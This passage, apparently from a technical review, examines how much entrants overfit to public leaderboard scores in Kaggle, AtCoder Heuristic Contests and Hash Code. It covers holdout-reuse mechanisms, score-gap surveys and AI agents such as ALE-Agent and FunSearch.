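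Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed a variant called LadderBoot, which uses the Ladder's rule for deciding whether to update the display but shows a noisier number. It takes $b$ bootstrap samples of the visible cases, each drawn at random with replacement and as large as the original set, and displays the average of their scores. The resampling makes it harder to spot which submission caused a real jump. In the simulated example, averaging ten samples hid the jumps well, but averaging 100 or 1,000 left too little noise to hide them. On data from an Alzheimer's disease challenge with the answers shuffled, LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder at every setting they tried.

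An attacker can still remove the noise by submitting the same model many times and averaging the scores. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest rejecting duplicates and keeping some limit on submissions. They expect that a contest that now allows three submissions could perhaps allow 30 or 300, depending on the mechanism. These figures are illustrative, and they have no theorem for the safe number.

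*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the Ladder's guarantee by adding random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to the released score. This lowers the proven error from order $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. For a million rows, that is 0.004 instead of 0.01 before constants. Hardt also proves that no mechanism can beat the $n^{-1/3}$ rate if its released scores stay close to the actual visible scores. He notes that the bootstrapped variants have no better theoretical bound than the original Ladder.

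The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues lets an analyst with full access to the training data check many candidate findings against a second, protected dataset. For each candidate, it compares the training score with the score on the protected data. If the two agree within a threshold that includes random noise, it returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the candidate passed. If they disagree, it returns the protected score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the protected set, provided that the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, lists this condition as a limitation.

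### Ordinary entrants

The upper bounds hold for honest entrants as well as attackers, but they do not predict a typical entrant's gap. The attacks show only that someone who sets out to inflate a visible score can do it. A Kaggle entrant normally has no reason to submit a majority vote of random guesses, because prizes depend on how well the model does on the hidden set.

Blum and Hardt suggest why ordinary use of a leaderboard may do little harm. An entrant who checks only whether the latest submission is clearly better than the previous best, and ignores small differences, is in effect applying the Ladder to their own scores. Most of the information in the scores then doesn't affect the next submission. Roelofs and colleagues examined what entrants do in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

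An analyst can overfit to holdout data without intending to. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who follows a common procedure: find the features that correlate with the label in the training data, confirm each correlation on the holdout data, and combine the strongest into a classifier. The analyst had 10,000 features of pure noise and 10,000 holdout rows with random labels. A classifier built from 500 features scored over 63 percent on the holdout data, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. The same procedure did not overfit when the analyst checked correlations through the reusable holdout, even with less noise than the proof requires. When the researchers gave 20 of the features a weak real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier using the reusable holdout.

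The simulated analyst checked thousands of correlations against the holdout data, which a Kaggle entrant with five submissions a day cannot do. Teams in the Photo Quality competition averaged nine submissions, scored on 3,600 visible rows. On a two-class task of that size, even a deliberate boosting attack with nine submissions would raise visible accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points.

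## What Kaggle's public and private scores show

In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues published the first large survey of how much Kaggle entrants overfit to the public leaderboard. They used Meta Kaggle, a dataset released by Kaggle that includes the public and private scores of past submissions. They kept classification competitions that had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and whose metric was used in at least ten competitions.

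Of the remaining 120 competitions, 34 used accuracy, 40 used AUC, and 46 used average precision or forms of log-loss. *AUC* is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

### The 2019 survey

For each competition scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues plotted the private accuracy of every submission against its public accuracy. If entrants were mostly fitting the public rows, public accuracy would keep rising while private accuracy stalled. In 33 of the 34 competitions, public and private accuracy rose together, and a line fitted to the points stayed close to the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

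They also averaged the gap over all submissions in each competition. In 29 competitions the average was between about −2 and +2 percentage points, with positive and negative values roughly balanced. The remaining five, or 15 percent, had larger positive gaps, and each had an unusual test set. In TAU Robot Surface Detection, the organisers confirmed that the public and private rows did not come from the same distribution. In another competition, the roughly 4,000 test recordings of brain activity came from only seven people. A third had only 90 public rows, and the last two had only 209 and 100 private rows.

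With 90 rows and an accuracy of 80 percent, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove it, because they all share the same 90 rows. In these five competitions, Roelofs and colleagues also found that the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptation should have been strongest. They therefore did not count the five as cases of adaptive overfitting. Still, noise should produce large negative gaps as often as large positive ones, and the four competitions with small test sets all had positive gaps. All four would be positive by chance one time in sixteen, so some overfitting in them remains possible.

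Entrants near the top have the most reason to tune to the public score, so the survey also examined the top 10 percent of submissions by public accuracy. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the fitted line for this group stayed within about one point of the diagonal, where public and private scores are equal. Public scores were about one point higher than private scores in the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge and about one point lower in the TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge.

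The third comparison used the random-split test described earlier, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Without overfitting, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were roughly even in the competition with the most submissions (35,247), "Can we predict voting outcomes?". The other three competitions had more small values than an even spread would produce. Small values were least common among the teams' first submissions and most common among the top 10 percent.

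Adaptation would produce that order, but so would selection bias from choosing the top 10 percent by public score. The test also treats each submission as if it had its own random split, although all submissions share one split. With large test sets, the test can detect very small effects. In the Allstate challenge, which had almost 200,000 test rows and accuracies around 55 percent, a random split would produce a gap with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, so even a small gap of one point would be about four standard deviations.

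Roelofs and colleagues concluded that mild overfitting had occurred in some competitions, usually by less than one percentage point of accuracy. They suggested 10,000 test rows as a reasonable minimum. Competitions scored by AUC, average precision or log loss looked similar on the plots, but Meta Kaggle lacks the individual predictions needed to test whether chance could explain their gaps between public and private scores. The survey did not cover regression competitions.

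### Newer measurements

Bönisch and Losaria extended the comparison to 2025 with a different measure. For each competition, they took the absolute difference between each participant's public and private scores, averaged it, and divided by the range of public scores:

$$D=100\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{public}_i-\text{private}_i|}{\max(\text{public})-\min(\text{public})}.$$

Their estimate of 5 to 10 percent is an average of $D$, so it does not mean entrants typically lose 5 to 10 percent of their score. Because $D$ uses absolute differences, sampling noise raises it even when the average gap is zero. $D$ also depends on how low the weakest entries score. An average change of one accuracy point gives a $D$ of 2.5 percent if public scores range from 50 to 90, and 20 percent if they range from 85 to 90. $D$ can be used to identify unusual competitions, but not to separate overfitting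 from the other components of the gap.

The largest spike in Bönisch and Losaria's timeline, in early 2024, came from the Optiver competition on closing stock prices. Public errors fell almost to zero, while private errors, measured on later market data, varied widely and improved only slowly. They attribute the gap to how easy it is to fit a fixed public test set. Nobody can forecast stock prices almost perfectly, so the best public scores presumably reflected knowledge of the answers. The difference in period between the public and private data may also have widened the gap.

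A smaller spike at the end of 2021 came mainly from the RSNA-MICCAI brain tumour competition, in which entrants tried to predict a genetic feature of a tumour from MRI scans. With only about 310 samples, scores were barely distinguishable from those of random submissions.

In eight medical-imaging competitions on Kaggle, *Machine learning for medical imaging* found that the differences between public and private scores were often larger than the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10-percent mark. A difference between the two scores can therefore decide who wins even when it is too small to matter for judging a method.

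*Predicting drug approvals* reports close agreement between public and private scores in a Novartis contest with about 3,000 submissions. But the "private" score covered the whole test set, including the public part. If half the rows were public, this overlap would halve any gap, so the agreement is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks.

Scores dropped much more in the 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge. According to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), 20 teams in its planning track averaged a public score of 54.0 and a private score of 42.7. The public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. These three teams' scores are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that each was based on about eleven tasks. The organisers retested only each team's best public submission, so selection bias accounts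 for part of the drop.

In the challenge's execution track, scores dropped almost nothing on average from public to private, but the correlation between the two was −0.13. The retrospective concludes that the public scores were uninformative. With only 13 teams, however, an observed correlation of −0.13 is also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.45.

### How crowding produces a shake-up

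Kaggle entrants usually measure a shake-up by the average absolute change in rank, divided by the number of teams $N$:

$$\text{shake-up}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|r_i^{\text{public}}-r_i^{\text{private}}|}{N},$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of team $i$. The figure is 0 if no team moves. It is about one third if the private order is random, and close to one half if it is the exact reverse of the public order.

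In the following example, each team has the same gap in both contests, and the average gap is zero.

| Team | Crowded contest, public | Crowded contest, private | Spread-out contest, public | Spread-out contest, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.04 | 90.00 | 94.00 | 93.96 |
| B | 90.03 | 90.01 | 92.00 | 91.98 |
| C | 90.02 | 90.02 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| D | 90.01 | 90.03 | 88.00 | 88.02 |
| E | 90.00 | 90.04 | 86.00 | 86.04 |

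No ranks change in the spread-out contest. In the crowded one, the ranks change by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 places, an average of 2.4, so the shake-up is 0.48. The largest gap is 0.04 percentage points, or four rows in a test set of 10,000. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their survey for this reason, although the competitions with large shake-ups were generally the ones their analysis flagged.

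*Classifier uncertainty* notes that the accuracies of Kaggle entries sometimes differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose two models have equal long-run accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 5 percent of rows. On 10,000 private rows, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.22 points, so a lead of 0.1 points is weak evidence that one model is better.

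Scores were even closer together in a 2026 competition to improve a language model's answers to nine kinds of reasoning puzzle. Its hidden test set had about 500 problems, produced by the same generators as the training problems. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, reports that 2,236 of the 4,355 teams scored 0.85 or more but only 66 exceeded 0.87.

Patel also published the scores of seven submissions, six of his own and one from a reference model. All the scores are multiples of 0.004, which suggests 250 public and 250 private problems. If so, more than 2,000 teams shared five or six possible scores, and one more correct answer could move a team up hundreds of places.

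The reference model had the highest public score of the seven, 0.856, but scored only 0.832 in private. Patel's best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that ranked fourth of the seven in public, with 0.844. He had not selected it for the final ranking. He attributes the reference model's drop to overfitting and calls the public score an unreliable way to choose a submission.

Chance alone can explain the drop of six problems out of 250, since slightly more than half of all random splits would produce a gap at least that large. If the two halves are the same size, the submission that Patel regretted not choosing has an average public and private score of 0.852. Two of his other submissions have the same average, and the reference model has 0.844. Picking the best private score after the contest also introduces selection bias.

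### Named shake-ups and their causes

In a contest to predict from CT scans whether head and neck tumours were related to the virus HPV, the team that led the public leaderboard with an AUC of 1.0 finished last on the private one with 0.52, barely better than guessing. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* attributes the fall to overfitting. Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain it. Even if the public set had only five patients with HPV-related tumours and five without, a model that ranked them at random would get a perfect AUC once in 252 attempts on average. The team had probably tuned its model closely to the public cases or inferred some of their labels.

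Inferring the labels is much easier when the public set is small. A Kaggle lung-cancer competition had only 198 public patients and displayed the log-loss to five digits. During the contest, one participant worked out every public label from these scores and shared the method. Several others then used it to get perfect public scores, according to *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*. Two of the ten best models on the final test set had done worse than random guessing on the public set.

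Some organisers introduce a distribution shift on purpose. In Ribonanza, a competition to predict chemical measurements on RNA molecules, the public test sequences were at most 206 units long, while most of the private ones were between 207 and 457 units long. *Ribonanza* explains that the organisers wanted models that also worked on longer molecules.

The M5 Forecasting competition involved both a shift in the data and tuning to the public score. Entrants forecast daily sales of Walmart products for two 28-day periods and saw live scores only for the first. Bönisch and Losaria report that many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a "magic" factor of about 1.02 to 1.05. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, and the factor improved the public score. In June 2016 sales did not rise as expected, and the inflated forecasts were too high. Some of the public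 top 100 fell far in the ranking, while entrants who had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

M5 is unusual because even a very large public set would not have prevented this. A common multiplier shifts all the forecasts in the same direction, so adding more products doesn't average the error out. The multiplier may well have improved forecasts for other products in the public period. In that case, the teams had learned something true about one month and assumed it would hold for the next, which is not adaptive overfitting in the strict sense.

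Limiting submissions would have made the multiplier harder to tune, but teams could have found it from past sales alone. Patel describes how entrants in the reasoning competition discussed which operation a model should assume for one type of puzzle when the examples didn't reveal it. Unlike the multiplier, this choice could hardly have been justified without the leaderboard. One option raised the public score but lowered the private one.

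### Why the gaps are usually small

A deliberate boosting attack can inflate a public score by many points, yet the survey found average gaps of at most about two points in all but five accuracy competitions. The number of rows explains much of this in the largest competitions. "Can we predict voting outcomes?" had about 249,000 public rows, so sampling noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points. The best of 35,000 independent, equally good submissions would be inflated by about 0.4 points. The TensorFlow speech competition had only 3,171 public rows and more than 24,000 submissions, so other factors must also contribute.

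One possibility is that entrants submit similar models, whose correlated scores reduce selection bias. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were independent.

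Mania and colleagues used this similarity to tighten the guarantee for candidates fixed in advance. For 50,000 images and an average accuracy of 75.6 percent, the ordinary calculation allows 257,397 models before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5 percent. Accounting for the similarity allows about four times as many. They also examined models from an automated search over neural-network designs, which used earlier results to choose later candidates. Those models agreed on 97.5 percent of images, compared with the roughly 94 percent expected if models with their accuracy of 96.8 percent made mistakes independently.

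In both cases, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' results on the same image. By the formula given earlier, a correlation of that size would reduce selection bias by about a third, so similarity can only partly explain small gaps. Mania and colleagues ask whether models are equally similar outside image classification. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that models are also this similar on Kaggle, where many entrants use the same software libraries, but they cannot check without the individual predictions.

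Having many possible labels also makes an attack harder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, considered an attacker who knows nothing about the labels. With $m$ equally likely classes, $k$ queries and $n$ rows, the highest visible accuracy the attacker can reach is about

$$\frac1m+\tilde O\!\left(\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}},\ \frac{k}{n}\right\}\right),$$

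where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. While the square root is the larger term, reaching a given gain takes a number of queries proportional to the number of classes.

*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) shows why with a single-query attack. The attacker labels every row as class 1, keeps that answer if the accuracy is at least $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of classes, and otherwise labels every row as class 2. The gain comes from chance differences in how many rows each class has. On 10,000 rows, the accuracy of the first guess has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points with two classes but only 0.1 with 100, so the attacker has less to gain. The paper extends this idea to many queries and gives efficient attacks that match the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

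The protection weakens after about $n/m$ queries, when the second term becomes larger than the first. On ImageNet, with 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, this takes only 50 queries. The protection also weakens if the attacker already has a good model. Feldman and colleagues started with a model that was about 75 percent accurate and found it most effective to choose only between the model's most likely labels for each image. Their best attack gained about three points with 5,000 queries, while a boosting attack on a two-class task with 50,000 rows would gain about ten.

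This explanation cannot apply to most Kaggle competitions. AUC and ordinary log-loss, which are normally used for two-class tasks, were the metrics in 55 of the 120 competitions surveyed. The gaps in those competitions were generally no larger than in the rest.

Entrants may also avoid overfitting by checking submissions on their own validation data. If they choose a model using only held-out training rows, its public score has no selection bias, even after hundreds of trials. If they accept only changes that improve both the validation and public scores, they still select partly for luck on the public rows, but each change must also do well on rows that the leaderboard never scored.

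Bönisch and Losaria report that models tuned by cross-validation held up better in M5 than those with multipliers. They also found that the dominant topic in forum discussions of 418 competitions with prizes of at least $10,000 included validation and leaderboard scores. This shows that entrants care about validation, but not how much it reduces the gap between public and private scores. Measuring that would require comparing similar entrants with and without their own validation data.

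Small gaps between public and private scores probably have several causes. Entrants may ignore minor differences in score, as Blum and Hardt suggested. Their methods may also have short descriptions, which would leave little room to encode the visible answers.

### Human entrants and large test sets

The survey covers people who submitted a few times a day, mostly to competitions with thousands of test rows. The largest gaps between public and private scores came from competitions with small or unusual test sets, which Roelofs and colleagues treated as outliers. The survey's evidence is therefore weakest for small test sets and frequent submissions, the conditions under which theory predicts the most overfitting.

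Teams in the survey's TensorFlow speech competition collectively reused the public rows heavily, making almost eight submissions for every row, yet the best submissions scored slightly better on the private rows. But many teams made these submissions, and each saw detailed feedback only on its own work and whatever others chose to share. A single entrant with all 24,000 scores could have learned far more about the public rows.

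The suggested minimum of 10,000 rows was enough for ordinary entrants, but for the same reason it does not guarantee safety against overfitting. On a two-class task of that size, a boosting attack with 450 queries, about three months at five a day, would raise public accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points, and one with 5,000 queries would raise it by 21. An AI agent with unrestricted access to the scorer could make 5,000 queries, though it would not necessarily use them for such an attack.

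By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. That is about 100 scores per task, or about thirteen times the rate in the speech competition. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

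## Overfitting in heuristic programming contests

An AHC program can check its own answers while it runs. In the delivery problem of AHC006, it can calculate the length of any route from the coordinates in the input, so it can use its two seconds to compare many routes and print the shortest one it finds. A Kaggle model can't check its predictions this way, because the test data doesn't include the labels.

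Most of the optimisation in a heuristic contest happens while the program runs, and it starts afresh on every input. An entrant can overfit only the choices written into the program beforehand.

### Choices that can overfit

Many AHC programs use *simulated annealing*. The program starts from a valid answer, makes random changes, and keeps each change that improves the answer. It also keeps some harmful changes, with a probability that depends on a number called the temperature, which falls as time runs out. The entrant chooses the starting and final temperatures and how often the program tries each kind of change. If the entrant picks the values that give the best live score on 100 inputs, the chosen values will partly suit those inputs by chance.

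The random seed is a simpler case. It fixes the sequence of random numbers, so a new seed changes every answer slightly without making the program better or worse on average. If the score on a single input varies by 1 percent from seed to seed, the mean over 100 inputs varies by 0.1 percent. An entrant who must wait five minutes between submissions could try 48 seeds in four hours, and the best would score about 0.22 percent too high. A system test would remove that gain on average, but most short contests don't have a system test.

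Programs may also treat some inputs specially, for example by switching to a slower method when the input is small. If 5 percent of inputs are small, a live score based on 100 inputs includes only about five that test this rule, and the entrant sees only the total.

The time limit can cause a more abrupt failure. A program that searches longer usually finds better answers, so choosing programs by score favours those that run close to the limit. Imajuku and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote programs for ALE-Bench that took 1.98 of the 2 seconds allowed. Small fluctuations in running time pushed a few of the ranking runs over the limit, which reduced the whole score to zero.

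A few dozen local runs can easily miss this risk. A program with a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit on any one input will get through 50 inputs 61 percent of the time, but through 150 inputs only 22 percent of the time.

### Testing on new inputs

With an instance generator, an entrant can test all these choices on inputs that played no part in making them. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a program's score has a standard deviation of 10 percent from one input to the next, and that the scores of two versions correlate at 0.9. On a single input, the difference between the versions then has a standard deviation of

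$$10\%\times\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}\approx4.5\%.$$

A comparison on 100 inputs has a standard error of 0.45 percent, so if the new version is really 0.2 percent better, the comparison shows it to be better only about two times in three. On 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.045 percent and a wrong choice is very unlikely. Those inputs would also include about 500 of the small ones in the example above, and would almost certainly reveal a 1 percent risk of running out of time.

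Testing every candidate this thoroughly takes too long in a short contest. ALE-Agent needed about ten seconds to run a program on 50 inputs with 13 parallel threads. At that speed, running one program on 10,000 inputs takes 33 minutes. An entrant with 1,000 candidates could instead run each on 50 inputs, then run the ten best on 1,000 new inputs each. The second round would take 33 minutes. Under the same assumptions, choosing among 1,000 equally good candidates on 50 inputs inflates the winner's score by 1.4 percent, while choosing among ten on 1,000 inputs inflates it by about 0.15 percent.

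Neither kind of inflation affects the official score, because AtCoder doesn't score programs on the entrant's local inputs. Overfitting to those inputs hurts an entrant only if it leads them to submit a worse program than another they had already written.

Local testing is less informative in contests with relative scoring. In AHC025, for example, an entrant's score on each input depended on how their result ranked among all participants' results. Entrants in such contests can generate their own inputs but not their rivals' answers, so they have to guess which improvements will gain the most places.

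If an entrant has tested a program on thousands of new inputs, any drop in the system test should be mostly due to chance. Under the assumptions above, a comparison of two programs on 150 inputs has a standard error of nearly 0.4 percent even if neither was tuned to the provisional inputs, so a lead smaller than that could easily disappear.

No published analysis appears to compare the provisional and system-test scores of a long AHC, or to survey AHCs as Roelofs and colleagues surveyed Kaggle. The nearest figures are the two leading scores from the contest at competitiveprogramming.info, which changed by less than 0.2 percent after rescaling. That change could easily be due to chance, and two scores from one contest are too few to estimate how much entrants typically overfit.

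### Hash Code, where the inputs are the task

In Hash Code, a programming contest that Google used to run, teams of two to four people received the input files and submitted their outputs. The organisers scored only those outputs, so a program that was useless on every other input could still win. Tuning a program to a particular file was part of the task, and there were no hidden inputs on which it could score worse.

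In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) applied the AI system FunSearch to the online qualification rounds from 2015 to 2022. In FunSearch, a language model repeatedly rewrites a piece of code, and an evaluator scores each version so that the best ones can serve as starting points for the next. The researchers wrote most of each program themselves and used FunSearch to improve one function, which rated the possible next steps of a *greedy* algorithm. Such an algorithm builds an answer by always taking the step that looks best at the moment.

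The researchers treated each input file as a separate problem and measured every version by the points it earned on that file. In two hours, half the length of a Hash Code contest, the system evaluated about 10,500 programs on average, and its solutions would have qualified for the final in all but two of the eight rounds. With more time, they reached the top 1 percent of teams in all eight and beat the best human team in five.

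Some of the resulting code is clearly tied to its input. The 2015 round had a single input file, describing the servers and rows of a data centre. The researchers' starting function scored 348 points on it, the best function found in two hours scored 405, and a longer run reached 413, enough for first place. The 413-point function gives a strongly negative rating to any server that takes up more than 125 slots, and multiplies the rating by 11 if a server's capacity per slot exceeds 7.95. There is no reason to expect those thresholds to suit another list of servers.

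In other cases most of the gain came from a rule that looks general. In one file from 2018, the task was to schedule rides for a fleet of self-driving cars. The starting function, which gave each car the first ride that met its conditions, scored 3.5 million points. Within two hours, FunSearch found a short function that scored 11.7 million by choosing the ride the car could begin soonest among those it could finish on time. A much longer run raised this to 12.3 million with a function full of special bonuses and penalties, some of which depend on whether the time is before 3,600 or after 20,900. One line of that function has no effect because it compares two numbers where it should add 2,000 points.

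The short rule accounts for about 94 percent of the total improvement on that file. It would probably help with other sets of rides too, but the constants added later might help or hurt. Veličković and colleagues did not report running the function on other files, and the contest gave them no reason to. Their Hash Code results show that FunSearch can find very good answers to a given instance but don't measure how well the evolved programs work on new ones.

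### A measured gap on AHC039

The same researchers also tried FunSearch on a variant of AHC039, a four-hour contest held in November 2024. Each input gives the positions of mackerel and sardines on a map. The program has to draw a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The researchers generated 150 inputs for FunSearch using AtCoder's published method.

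Their program divided the map into square cells and added one cell at a time to the polygon, using the evolved function to choose which. The best function scored 541,173 on the 150 inputs. The researchers expected some of that score to come from changes that suited only those inputs, so they generated 1,500 new ones and ran a final version of the program on them. It averaged 3,521.9 points per input, equivalent to 528,285 for 150 inputs, which is 12,888 points, or 2.4 percent, lower than the original score.

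Scores on individual new inputs had a standard deviation of 424.4, so a total over 150 random inputs has a standard deviation of about 5,200 points. After allowing for uncertainty in the average over the 1,500 new inputs, the gap is about 2.4 standard deviations. By chance alone, a program's first score would be too high by at least this much about once in 100 attempts.

Before running the program on the new inputs, the researchers removed some inefficiencies from the version FunSearch had tuned and let it try four cell sizes on each input and keep the best result. If these changes had any effect on the score, they should have raised it, so the original program would probably have shown a larger gap.

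Selection bias can explain part of it. FunSearch generated at least 30,000 programs in this experiment. If these had been fixed in advance and equally good, with scores correlated at 0.9, picking the best on 150 inputs would have inflated its score by about 1.3 percent. That leaves a little over one percentage point unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could account for this, since FunSearch built its programs on earlier high scorers. An easy set of 150 inputs could too, since chance differences in difficulty between sets of that size shift scores with a standard deviation of about 1 percent.

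Veličković and colleagues estimated from the program's performance on the new inputs that it would have finished between ninth and seventeenth in the contest. Its score on the tuning inputs is above the range they used for that estimate, so it would have corresponded to ninth place or better. By this measure the overfitting was mild, and the program was still far better than the one the researchers had started with.

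The researchers also noticed that the function evolved on 150 inputs relied less on peculiarities of the data than the Hash Code functions, which had each evolved on a single file. It favours cells that are near the centre of the map or touch the existing polygon. It also takes into account the fish in the surrounding area, which suits the AHC039 generator because the generator places fish in clusters.

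An AHC rewards a program for suiting its input generator, because the ranking inputs come from that generator too. The 1,500 new inputs therefore don't show whether the function would work on fish scattered evenly over the map. A routing heuristic that a language model has evolved on evenly spread customers could likewise pass a test on more customers of that kind, which measures overfitting to the particular instances, but fail a test on customers grouped in towns, which measures transfer to another distribution.

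### AI entries in live contests

AtCoder restricts the use of generative AI in AHCs but gave Sakana AI permission to enter ALE-Agent. OpenAI has competed at the World Tour Finals, AtCoder's annual championship for top programmers. The best-known AI results come from contests that determine their final rankings in different ways.

| Contest | Length | AI entry and place | Inputs that decided the ranking |
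|---|---|---|---|
| AHC046 (2025) | 4 hours | ALE-Agent, 154th | Live inputs |
| AHC047 (2025) | 4 hours | ALE-Agent, 21st | Probably live inputs |
| World Tour Finals 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI, 2nd | New inputs |
| AHC058 (2025) | 4 hours | ALE-Agent, 1st | Probably live inputs |
| World Tour Finals 2026 | 2 days | OpenAI, 1st | New inputs |

Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* attributes the AHC047 result partly to the number of programs ALE-Agent tries. A person might revise a program a dozen times in four hours, while ALE-Agent generates hundreds or thousands of candidates and scores nearly all of them locally. In AHC046, for example, an early version checked its best program every five minutes and submitted it only if it had improved.

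Contestants in AHC058 had to plan production in which some machines make apples and others make more machines. Sakana AI reports that ALE-Agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the contest. The run cost about $1,300.

The final ranking in that contest was almost certainly also based on the inputs used for the live scores. Sakana AI's account mentions no system test, AtCoder listed none in the rules of the previous contest, AHC057, and Imajuku and colleagues describe ranking without one as normal for short contests. If there was no system test, no later run checked whether ALE-Agent's program would also have come first on another set of inputs.

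However, ALE-Agent had little opportunity to overfit the live inputs. Its first submission, made two hours into the contest, took first place before it had received any live scores. It then competed closely with a human entrant, yosupo, and regained the lead for good after about two and a half hours. If the wait between submissions was five minutes, as in AHC057, it could have collected at most about 25 live scores. Its thousands of model calls gave it far more local feedback than a human could use, but no extra access to the live scorer.

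The winning program also contained general improvements. The problem's author had expected entrants to settle on an overall plan and then refine its details with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent's annealing could also rebuild large parts of the plan at once, which helped it escape plans that no small change could improve. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AHCs at AtCoder and co-wrote the ALE-Bench paper, thought this had probably given the agent its advantage. The runner-up used a similar idea. Unlike a lucky seed, such a method should help on any input from the generator.

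The World Tour Finals provide a stricter check on overfitting because AtCoder ranks the finalists by a system test. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) recalls that OpenAI's model worked autonomously for the full ten hours, lost its early lead and finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. The article includes neither the model's provisional score nor its final score, so the gap between them is unknown. But a program that depended heavily on the provisional inputs would probably not have kept second place among a dozen of the world's best competitors.

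AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) again used a system test, and this time OpenAI won. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Psyho as saying that it "completely demolished human competitors", even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour humans. He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. It is unclear whether he meant the provisional or the final scores, but a lead that large is unlikely to depend on which inputs AtCoder drew.

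### Long contests in ALE-Bench

AI systems did worse on the long contests in ALE-Bench than on the short ones. Imajuku and colleagues measure this with AtCoder's *performance* figure, which converts a rank in one contest into a number, usually between 0 and 3,500. Human entrants average about 1,250 in both formats. The two ALE-Agent rows below cover ten of the 40 problems, five from each format, so they are not directly comparable with the first two rows.

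| System | Model responses per problem | Short contests | Long contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | about 150 | 1,677 | 1,307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 80 | 1,389 | 1,301 |
| ALE-Agent, one line of revisions | about 80 | 1,448 | 1,079 |
| ALE-Agent, 30 branches at a time | about 890 | 2,285 | 1,474 |

The response counts are estimates based on the reported costs. They roughly match the earlier program counts of more than 100 for o4-mini-high and about 1,000 for the full ALE-Agent.

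Overfitting to the 50 local inputs on which the AI systems chose their programs probably does not explain why they did worse in long contests, even though the larger system tests there could have exposed it. In ALE-Bench, the ranking inputs are new to the agent in both short and long contests, so overfitting should have lowered its results in both. Human entrants also saw live scores in short contests, which should have made the AI systems look worse there, but they looked better.

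Time is a more likely explanation. The researchers stopped every run after four hours, even for contests that gave people 199 to 367 hours. The long contests also tend to need more elaborate solutions. All six problems on which o4-mini-high reached a performance of 2,000 or more came from short contests and were well suited to simulated annealing. Sakana AI adds that ALE-Agent had trouble designing algorithms that depend on careful experiments with a program's behaviour.

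The two versions of ALE-Agent provide more direct evidence. The version with the wider search used about ten times as many responses and chose among far more programs on the same number of local inputs, which gave it more opportunity to overfit. Its performance on the ranking inputs was still higher on all ten problems, by an average of almost 400 points in the long contests, so the better programs it found more than made up for any extra overfitting.

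Imajuku and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. ALE-Agent might have done better if it had tested its best candidates on new inputs before choosing one. Comparing each chosen program's average score on the 50 local inputs with its average on the ranking inputs would show how much it overfitted, but the benchmark's published tables include only the ranking results.

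## Whether AI agents overfit on Kaggle tasks

An agent gets no score from MLE-bench while it works on a past Kaggle competition. If it overfits, it overfits to labelled rows that it has set aside from its training data.

AIDE, the agent program that gave Chan and colleagues their best results, prompts a language model to write a script that trains a model and scores it on held-back training rows. AIDE runs the script, then prompts the language model to repair or improve it. It repeats this for up to 24 hours or 500 scripts and submits the one it selects as best, mainly by validation score. With OpenAI's o1-preview, AIDE won a medal in 16.9 percent of competitions.

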